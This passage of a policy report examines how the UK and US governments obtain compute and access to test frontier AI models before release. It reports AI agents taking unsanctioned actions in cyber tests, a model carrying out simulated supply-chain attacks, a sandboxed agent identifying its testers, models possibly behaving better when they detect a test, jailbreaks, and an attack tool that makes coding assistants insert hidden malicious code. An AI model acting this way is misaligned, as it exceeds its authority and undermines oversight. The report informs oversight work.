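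Some evidence suggests that this wider group finds real problems. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used NAIRR compute to study AI coding assistants. They built a tool, MalInstructCoder, to test whether an attacker could manipulate an assistant into adding hidden malicious code while its work still looked normal. NSF reports that they uncovered a new security risk. Governments can learn of a weakness from such work even when the researchers never test the newest closed models, because similar training methods may produce similar flaws.

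Critics can reply that oversight requires much more than compute. NAIRR can't require a company to hand over a model or delay a release, and its application process takes longer than many pre-release tests. Its machines are too small for research at the scale of frontier training, but large enough for a lot of testing. If NSF reserved 5% of the 1,360 newer chips for safety research, researchers would have nearly 600,000 chip-hours a year, enough for about 300 of the open-weight tests in the table or six of the 15-run training experiments.

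Dependence on companies is the more serious weakness, because more public chips would not solve it. Academics can study closed models only on terms that the developers accept. NSF could improve those terms at little cost by asking donors for multi-year commitments, access to models without safeguards for researchers who can handle them securely, and a review process in which no company sees plans to test its own model. Developers might refuse, since the programme is voluntary. If they did, NAIRR would still be useful for studying open-weight models and developing better tests, but checks on closed models before release would depend on the government's own agreements with developers.

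## What can the UK test, and on whose machines?

Britain has a large public AI supercomputer, but it mainly serves scientists and start-ups. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests closed models before their release, does much of its best-known work under voluntary agreements, on models that run on their developers' machines.

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, moved AISI closer to the centre of government. He abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed AISI, and put the institute in a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. AISI's official page lists it as part of the Cabinet Office. The move did not give AISI any legal power to demand a model from a company.

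### The AI Research Resource

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) consists of two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. The government announced £300 million for its first phase in 2023. Isambard-AI has 5,444 of Nvidia's H100-generation chips, and Dawn began with more than 1,000 Intel chips. If every chip in Isambard-AI worked all year, the machine would provide

5,444 × 8,760 ≈ 47.7 million chip-hours.

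That is about four times what the newer chips open to NAIRR applicants in the United States could provide. Isambard-AI would still take more than seven years to repeat the training of Grok 4. But an 800-run hacking test of a trillion-parameter open-weight model takes about 1,900 chip-hours, equivalent to 21 minutes of the whole machine's capacity.

AIRR is free for scientists, public bodies, start-ups and smaller companies, according to a written answer to the House of Lords by the minister Baroness Lloyd in February 2026 (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Applicants compete for blocks of time. *AIRR compute opportunity*, a call from the state research funding agency UKRI, offers between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI over six or 12 months. Successful applicants receive computing time but no money. A separate "Innovator" route offers 50,000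 to 150,000 GPU-hours for six months, according to Startup Mag.

Even the smallest of these awards would be enough to do the 800-run test about 26 times. The largest would cover 15 repeats of the 15-run training experiment described earlier and would use about 3% of Isambard-AI's capacity for a year.

Researchers who want to test AI models may have trouble succeeding in the UKRI call because it favours the government's "AI for Science" priorities, which include new materials, nuclear fusion, medical research and quantum technologies. It does not list AI safety or evaluation. A call in June 2025 was more promising for such work because its priorities included fundamental AI research and AI for defence and national security.

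Start-ups can also apply through Sovereign AI, the government's scheme for backing British AI companies. In three months it received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Meeting those requests would occupy all of Isambard-AI for about 17 months. Demand far exceeds supply, though applicants may ask for more than they need because the time is free. In June 2026 Sovereign AI announced that it would double the compute available to the start-ups it supports. Unless total capacity also grows, this will leave less for other users.

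### The promised expansion

Baroness Lloyd also said the government would invest up to £2 billion in public compute until 2030 and make AIRR 20 times larger by then. As part of this, it would spend £36 million to make Dawn six times larger by spring 2026. The twentyfold target dates from the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, and the official page *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* describes it as a minimum.

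The government has delivered the first phase, since Dawn is in use and Isambard-AI opened fully in July 2025. It is unclear whether the enlarged Dawn was ready by spring 2026. Most of the twentyfold expansion is still only planned, with four years left to complete it.

Growing 20-fold in five years means growing by a factor of

20^(1/5) ≈ 1.8

each year. The leading company supercomputers grew 2.7-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. If they kept that up for another five years, they would become more than 140 times as powerful while AIRR became 20 times as powerful. Britain could therefore meet its target in full and still fall further behind. This would mainly affect research that trains large models.

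### What AISI's priority access is worth

AISI says on its website that it has "priority access" to over £1.5 billion of compute in AIRR and the exascale supercomputing programme. (An exascale machine can do a billion billion calculations a second.) UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* had already promised priority access for the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government team that later became AISI.

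The £1.5 billion appears to be the value of whole machines that AISI shares with many other users, and it is not a budget that AISI can spend. The first phase of AIRR accounts for only about a fifth of it, and AISI doesn't list what makes up the rest. The figure is also old. GrantForward, a site that lists research grants, has a copy of AISI's description of itself that gives the same figure and dates from when AISI had just over 30 technical staff. AISI now has more than 100.

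AISI does not appear to publish how many GPU-hours it uses, but a rough calculation suggests that testing alone would not require many. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, reported as AISI's director that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models. Suppose AISI had hosted 30 trillion-parameter models on Isambard-AI and run five tests on each, all as large as the 800-run hacking test. It would have used

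30 × 5 × 1,900 = 285,000 chip-hours,

or 0.6% of the machine's capacity for one year. An ordinary research award could cover that.

Priority access is therefore more useful to AISI for research than for testing. Three of the 15-run training experiments would use about as much compute as all 150 of those tests. Both of the AISI projects on Isambard-AI described earlier involved training models. Priority could also help AISI when a developer releases a powerful open-weight model and ministers want an answer within days, because Isambard-AI may be busy with other users' jobs.

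Publicly owned machines don't meet all of AISI's research needs either. Its Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers, offers up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, £5 million would rent 2.2 million to 4.4 million chip-hours.

### Where the tests run

AISI builds the sandboxes for its cyber tests from virtual machines (simulated computers) on its own research platform, at least part of which runs in the cloud. In July 2026 AISI published the results of an exercise in which its engineers used frontier models to search the platform for cloud misconfigurations.

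When AISI tests a closed model, the model almost certainly stays on machines that its developer owns or rents. An institute with a copy of the weights would have white-box access, and Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried such access on a closed model by January 2026. AISI does not publish a breakdown of whose machines run its tests, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* concentrates on frontier models and adds open-source ones "where relevant". Since the strongest models are closed, developers' machines probably do most of the computing in AISI's tests of frontier models.

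This arrangement saves Britain a lot of money, and AISI does not have to guard the weights. It also means Isambard-AI gives AISI no protection if a developer ends the arrangement.

### What the companies have agreed to

By February 2024, AISI had begun testing models before their release. That November and December, it published joint tests with its American counterpart of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. By the end of 2025, according to Beaumont, AISI also had research agreements with Google DeepMind and was working with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere under their wider agreements with the British government. Microsoft followed with an agreement in May 2026.

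Google DeepMind's agreement covers shared data, joint publications and research on subjects such as monitoring a model's written reasoning. Microsoft's covers tests of high-risk abilities and safeguards, and research on how society can cope with AI. A company can sign such an agreement without promising to submit every new model.

For cyber tests, developers let AISI switch off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking. AISI describes this as a privilege of being a "trusted testing partner" and uses the access to measure the most a model can do. It tests safeguards separately. Beaumont reports that work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological weapons safeguards revealed dozens of weaknesses, including new "universal jailbreaks", which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. In 2026 AISI also attacked the monitors that frontier companies use internally to watch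 their own AI systems.

AISI can publish at least some unwelcome results, and sometimes does so quickly. In April 2026 it found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and that no other government body outside the United States had received the model for safety testing.

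Many other results stay private or appear only in combined form. By the end of 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models but had named only a handful in evaluation announcements on its blog. Some findings are too dangerous to publish, but outsiders can't easily tell whether AISI withheld a particular result for safety or because a company objected.

### Securing the test environment

In the July 2026 incident, agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 test runs. AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to make three changes before resuming them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that it had made all three changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluation work.

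The first thing AISI tightened after the incident was internet access. Its cyber tests had normally given agents the open internet, because a human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access each time, and it has committed to finer controls over what agents can reach. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open access is no longer standard in these tests.

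AISI also introduced monitoring of each test as it runs, which can flag or block actions that go beyond the task. It had previously relied on general security monitoring. Finally, its evaluation designers now have to assume that a capable model may go beyond its instructions, and limit in advance what it could do in that case. They also have to check that the model can solve each task in the intended way, since an agent may try forbidden methods if a task seems impossible.

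These precautions may make some tests less realistic. A real attacker can search the web and download new tools, so an agent on a restricted network might fail where it would otherwise succeed. AISI says it wants to keep its tests as realistic as they need to be. It could do this partly by copying useful tools and websites into the sandbox, although someone would have to guess which ones the agent will need.

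A test environment can also reveal too much to the model. In April 2026 AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. A model that detects a government test might behave better than it otherwise would. Such leaks could also expose sensitive work, such as research on weapons, to whoever operates the model.

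### A pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, in the middle of the pause. The company rated the model's cyber ability as "critical", according to Jones's *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI tested Astra before the release and published some of its findings on 28 September in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

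AISI wanted to know whether Astra would go beyond its instructions during a hacking test, as other models had in July. It ran the test with a tool called Petri, which uses language models to simulate the whole scenario, including the computer system. The replies to Astra's commands were generated text, so none of its actions could affect a real machine.

OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off so that AISI could see what Astra would attempt without them. In AISI's tests, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

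The comparison between the three models is more informative than their individual rates. Simulated replies can contain mistakes, and a model that suspects it is in a simulation may take risks it would avoid in real life. But if those flaws affected all three models in similar ways, they wouldn't explain why Astra behaved worse. The result doesn't show what an ordinary customer would experience, because the public version of Astra has its filters on.

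A test like this needs very little hardware from the government. AISI did not have to build a realistic network or keep it secure, although the simulation used extra tokens because other models generated the scenario. OpenAI supplied the version of Astra with its classifiers off, while AISI chose what to look for and published a result unflattering to OpenAI. But the public did not see the result until 25 days after the release, and AISI could not have delayed the release if OpenAI had refused.

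### When access stops

Two days before Astra's release, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without giving AISI access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) describes this as the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Anthropic gave American testing organisations access and said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad.

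The reason became clearer later that month, when *Politico* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them (recounted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An American official said the government wanted to secure US systems first, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. AISI had tested Astra before release only three weeks earlier, so either the US government had already finished testing Astra or it was not applying the policy consistently.

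| Model | Release in 2026 | AISI access before release |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | Yes |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | By June | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly withheld |

The last row is based on *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), which draws on the *Politico* report. Kelly could not get confirmation from either company.

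The White House then reversed its decision. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, cited a *Telegraph* report of 11 October that American developers could again share unreleased models with AISI. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days. That is the time between the two newspaper reports, so the actual interruption may have been longer, especially if the same policy was behind the decision on Mythos 5.1. AISI has continued to use its access since, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, draws on its pre-release testing.

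A refusal is especially damaging when a company does not sell the model to the public, because AISI cannot even buy access after the release and test the model with its safeguards on. This was the case with Mythos 5.1, which was available only to approved American organisations. AISI can also lose access to models already on sale. In June the US government restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended both for all users. AISI had already tested them, but it would have had trouble checking whether later fixes worked.

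Observers disagree about what this means for AISI. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, who called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI for more than another two years "unserious". He thinks the United States increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision on Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI. If he is right about capacity, keeping models from AISI could leave American officials less well informed too.

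### Whether a law would help

Some critics want Parliament to make testing compulsory. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June 2026, a peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Mythos and Fable before their launch, including ways to extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The peer asked for a legal power to delay or prevent such launches. According to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister did not dispute this account. She replied that the government had used the tests to advise companies on their defences, and that each industry's regulators were best placed to deal with AI risks in their field.

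AISI has not asked for such a power. It writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and would rather work with companies on good practice that could later become formal standards. This may help preserve the trust its access depends on. Developers share sensitive systems with AISI partly because it helps them find flaws, and they might share less with a regulator that could use those flaws against them.

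A law would probably work better against a reluctant company than against a reluctant foreign government. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a frontier model to British customers, so a developer that refused would lose a large market. But that condition would not cover a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic did not offer in Britain, and a British law could not make an American company break US export controls. In those cases Britain would need an agreement with the US government.

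Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should also become less dependent on early access. They want it to help British companies that test AI, and to do more research on subjects such as verifying and tracing the actions of AI agents. AISI could do both without seeing any unreleased model, but ministers would not learn from this work what the next model can do.

AISI can test open-weight models without the developer's consent, on machines that it rents or that the state owns. It evaluated two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in July 2026, and assessed a third, Kimi K3, jointly with CAISI. On cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap keeps shrinking, Britain's own machines will become more useful for judging what attackers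 can do.

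## On what terms does the US government test models before release?

The US government tests unreleased models through two arrangements, both of which depend on the developers' consent. The older one is a set of agreements between companies and the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISSI. The newer one, which comes from an executive order of June 2026, gives the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks.

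### Three names in three years

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, days after President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 but kept the institute. The Commerce Department renamed it CAISI in June 2025.

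The centre's second renaming, in October 2026, followed a White House meeting with AI executives. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that Trump officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence", and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) says some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate.

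Anthropic and OpenAI signed the centre's first agreements with developers in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements let the government receive each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out the other frontier companies.

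CAISI narrowed the second gap on 5 May 2026 by signing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the older agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements cover evaluations before and after release, and joint research. Developers often supply models with reduced or no safeguards, and experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The announcement does not specify how long CAISI has access to a model, which models a company must submit or what CAISI may publish.

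By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. Few of the results are public. The detailed assessments described earlier covered two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone could download.

### A centre without a permanent director

One director of the centre took the job in April 2026 and left within days. The next, Chris Fall, was in place by early May and resigned a few months later. The head of NIST, the centre's parent body, has since also served as the centre's acting director, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News.

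The centre also stopped publishing its reports. In August, members of Congress began to ask why, and in November the Associated Press found that the centre had not resumed publishing them. The earlier reports explained how the centre had set up its tests, which let outsiders judge the results and repeat some of them.

The centre's partners still publish some of their joint work with it. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments and businesses, has had a research agreement with the centre since February 2025. In October 2026, Scale released DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. The models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. They often identified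 a question as dual-use and answered it anyway.

The government chose the subject of DualChem, and Scale's experts supplied the questions. This division of labour is sensible for a small centre, but it does not replace official reports on particular models. Scale also has private customers, so the government would need its own staff to check that the test is fair to companies whether or not they do business with Scale.

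### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the executive order on 21 May, with company executives present, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. He called off the event because he disliked parts of the text and did not want to hold back American companies. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that the earlier version included a 90-day review period. The order he signed on 2 June limits the period to 30 days. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, argued that the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their releases.

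Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out the testing process. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. They also had to choose the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model meets that threshold after consulting other officials. Agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model scored.

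A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners might include power grid operators or banks, which could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their systems before criminals get a similar tool.

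The 30 days therefore lead up to the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. If a developer planned to give a model to its partners on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September. But 30 days is a maximum, and a company could offer three days. AISI's standard tests would fit into the full 30 days, but a long study with human volunteers might not.

Section 3 of the order ends by stating that it does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models. The government can therefore find that a model is dangerous and still have no power under the order to delay its release, though other laws may give it that power.

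The order also reduces CAISI's prominence. In May the centre had described itself as industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI. The order does not name it, and lists NIST only among the bodies that the lead agencies must consult. But the new benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so the centre's agreements remain important for other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

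### How voluntary is it?

Breaking Defense quotes Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, who warned that companies cannot refuse the label even if they decline to join the programme. The NSA applies the label using a test that companies can't see or contest.

This power is limited for unreleased models. Before release, the NSA cannot run its benchmark on a closed model unless the developer provides access, so it needs the developer's help even to decide whether the model qualifies. After release, it could test the public version without the developer's help, though the developer's filters might hide much of the model's hacking ability.

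The order sets no penalty for receiving the label or for refusing to take part. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that agencies could still create incentives to take part. For example, an agency might prefer to buy models that the government has reviewed.

Companies also have to consider the government's other powers. Ten days after the White House published the order, officials issued the directive that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, which it had launched three days earlier. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* traces the directive to national security concerns and a disagreement over a possible jailbreak. A company that cooperated in testing might expect to settle such a disagreement before launch, but it might also worry about giving officials evidence for a ban. The Congressional Research Service suggests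 that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' willingness to comply.

### The unpublished framework

The order left most practical details to a voluntary framework, which the agencies finished by the 1 August deadline. On 4 August the White House presented it to a group of companies at a staff-level meeting. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House still had not published the text. Most public information about the framework comes from people who spoke anonymously to reporters.

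According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies to closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Reviewers come from several parts of the administration. During the 30 days, the models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials encouraged companies to submit near-final versions. Testing these would make the results more relevant to what customers get but leave less time to fix serious problems.

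Under one reported rule, Axios wrote, "employees would be limited" in their access to a model during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, a company might have to restrict its use of its best model for up to a month, even for its own research. That would also limit the risk from companies using models internally before anyone outside has tested them. The phrase could instead mean only that few people may handle the copy under review.

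The framework excludes open-weight models. The government can download these after release and test them without permission, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, so excluding them matters less than excluding closed models would. But nobody can recall published weights, which makes testing before release especially valuable. Nolan also reports that companies working with open weights do not know whether they can submit a model voluntarily. Some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

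The list of participants is incomplete. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participating companies. Nolan reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but their agreement does not show which models they have since submitted. According to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026), the NSA's deputy director said on 27 August that the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the participating companies.

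In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US tests were finished. This suggests that both companies were taking part in practice, since the request would make little sense unless the government expected to receive those models. The request also bears on whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner, a question that Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) had raised in August.

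### Whose computers run the tests

Neither CAISI's announcement nor the executive order specifies whose computers run the models. CAISI probably tests most unreleased American models through an interface, because the developer then doesn't have to hand over the weights. It tested the OpenAI and Anthropic models in its GLM-5.2 assessment this way.

Such tests need not cost much. If all 40 evaluations had been as large as the 800-run hacking test described earlier, and every run had cost as much as AISI's most expensive one, the total would have been

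40 × $48,000 = $1.92 million

at customer prices. The centre had about 21 months to do this work, and receives about $10 million a year. Its real evaluations may have been much larger or smaller, and the developers may have charged it nothing.

The NSA's benchmark is harder to run this way because its questions are classified. Sending them to a developer's ordinary servers would expose them to machines and staff without security clearance. The agency could load a copy of the model into a classified government data centre, or rent space in one that a cloud company runs for government customers. It could also approve a sealed-off part of the developer's own data centre. The framework's reported rules on secure storage and access logs are consistent with all three options.

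The agency would need only a modest number of chips. On 16 H100s, the 800-run test of a trillion-parameter open-weight model would take about five days, so they could run six such tests in 30 days. A closed frontier model might be much larger and need a few more servers, which the NSA should be able to afford.

Security is probably the greater obstacle. The Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive details about models could attract attackers to federal systems. The order requires "appropriate" protection against leaks, hackers and disloyal insiders, but it provides no new money for this or for the tests, so the agencies have to use funds Congress has already approved.

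### Should the White House supervise the testers?

In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relied on two former government officials who spoke anonymously. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that the centre could soften or hide findings to please the president or the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argued that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should make policy on such powerful technology. Supporters of the change reply that being closer to Trump could bring a neglected centre more attention and perhaps more money.

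Britain offers some support for the second view. AISI moved into the prime minister's new office in July 2026 and has continued to publish results, including some that embarrassed developers. A tester close to the head of government can also warn people with the power to act. But Britain announced its change, while the American change is informal, so outsiders do not know which decisions White House staff can influence.

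No public evidence shows that anyone in the White House has changed a finding, but the centre has stopped publishing reports, so outsiders would be unlikely to notice if someone did. Publishing regularly would answer much of the criticism, whichever part of the government houses the centre. The Associated Press compares the centre with the federal road safety agency, which crash-tests cars and publishes the data.

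The loss of two directors is also concerning. An acting director who already runs NIST has less time to defend the centre's work, and staff may be reluctant to report bad news if they think their leader could soon be gone. Even under a permanent director, the Commerce Secretary would set the centre's priorities. The renegotiated agreements already reflect the secretary's instructions.

### Should the NSA check its own standard?

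The NSA helps write the benchmark and set the threshold, and its director then decides which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider with the right expertise is in a position to catch a mistake. For example, if the benchmark gives models too few tokens, the agency could place a dangerous model below the threshold. AISI's cyber tests, described earlier, showed that a small token budget can badly understate a model's abilities.

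The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research and development centres, which do long-term research for the government. Examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

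The proposal would make assessors independent of the companies but less independent of the NSA. The agency is part of the Defense Department, which would appoint the assessors and already pays for much of their work. An assessor that relies on the department for its next contract may hesitate to tell the NSA, one of the department's most powerful agencies, that the NSA's test is flawed. Congress could reduce this problem by having another department appoint the assessors, or by requiring the assessors to report disagreements to congressional committees with security clearance.

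An outside check would also take time, but the Federation of American Scientists considers the delay manageable. The assessors could save time by checking the benchmark on older models in advance and examining individual results only when a model scores near the threshold.

The federation also complains that the government has published no criteria for selecting trusted partners. Early access to a powerful hacking model can be a commercial advantage as well as a means of defence, because a bank that finds its weaknesses a month before its competitors find theirs is safer than they are. The federation wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does, so that a company can tell whether it qualifies and challenge an unfair refusal.

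The NSA may want to use these models as well as test them. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling security agencies to work with industry to make the best frontier models broadly available to their staff. According to the Congressional Research Service, the review period is meant to let agencies examine both offensive and defensive uses of a model. An intelligence agency might value a hacking ability that a safety tester would want the developer to remove. But few civilian bodies know as much as the NSA about how states attack computers, so excluding it would probably make the tests worse.

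### How much needs to be secret?

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions. Models can learn the answers to published tests, and Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that governments need questions no model has seen before. A hacking benchmark may also contain unpatched vulnerabilities or reveal which attack methods the NSA considers most important. Publishing the threshold carries some risk too, because a developer could train a model to score just below it.

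These arguments do not explain why the rules of the review are secret. A hacker gains little from knowing how many days the government has, which agencies take part or how a company can appeal. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official who said the government did not have to share the text with everyone just because it was unclassified, which is true but is not a reason to withhold it.

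Secrecy also gives an advantage to the companies that attended the meeting. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* notes that other companies might have to decide whether to take part without seeing the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for enforceable rules on AI, argues that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies can read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a critic of heavy regulation, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Both object to the secrecy, though they disagree about how much the government should control AI.

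NIST seems to have balanced openness and secrecy in another set of tests. In July 2026 it announced an evaluation programme that grades models on data available nowhere else (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The NSA could do something similar by publishing its procedures and the number of models it has reviewed, while keeping the questions and individual scores classified.

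### A testing centre in law

No law specifically establishes the centre, so an administration can rename it, move it or replace its leaders without asking Congress. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the House members behind the larger AI bill mentioned earlier, proposed changing this in a discussion draft released on 4 June 2026. The House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would require the Commerce Secretary to establish the centre within 60 days and appoint a director within another three months.

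The centre would evaluate American and foreign AI systems, develop voluntary standards and help allied countries with testing. It would rely on public information, material that companies volunteer, and reports from private auditors. According to ArcaMax, the draft would authorise a much larger budget for three years, after which the centre's powers would end. A statute would protect the centre from sudden abolition, but the Commerce Secretary would still choose its director.

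Large developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, an auditor licensed by the centre's director, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. The auditor would check whether the company had followed the law and was managing catastrophic risks adequately. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the audits would take place twice a year and that auditors would have some protection from lawsuits.

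The draft defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Training Grok 4 took about five times that many. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in certain ways, such as by helping to make a chemical or biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. The auditor, a private firm, would judge whether the company had reduced these risks enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh them. It would have little guidance on how to weigh possible deaths against economic gains.

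### From draft to bill

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part of the draft on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office does not mention the testing centre. The bill would instead create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license the auditors and receive incident reports.

Only "very large" developers would need continuing assessment by a licensed auditor. These are companies that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic would almost certainly qualify. Auditors could see unredacted records and internal assessments at any time. This would go well beyond voluntary disclosure, although the summary does not mention a right to test the model itself or the computing power needed to test it.

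The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use, a power the executive order does not provide. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to inform the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then order a suspension of up to 45 days under a provisional order or 90 days under a final one. Renewing a final order would require a new finding, and the developer could challenge any order in court.

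| | Centre's agreements | Executive Order 14409 | FRONTIER Act, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the model or company | CAISSI, with help from other agencies | NSA and other agencies | Licensed private auditors |
| Must the developer take part? | No | No | Yes, if it is large enough |
| Main subject | National security risks | Hacking ability | Catastrophic risks |
| Timing | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Continuing |
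| Power to stop a release | None | None | Temporary orders from the Commerce Secretary |

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers licensed auditors to detailed technical rules written into law, because auditors can change their methods as models improve. For example, a law that set a token budget in 2025 would already be out of date.

Relying on auditors would also change the government's job from testing models to judging the people who test them. It would still need experts who can recognise a poor evaluation. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* warns that the bill would give the Under Secretary many duties and 180 days to set up the required rules and systems, but provides little detail about the office itself. An understaffed office could accept auditors' plans that it lacks the skills to question.

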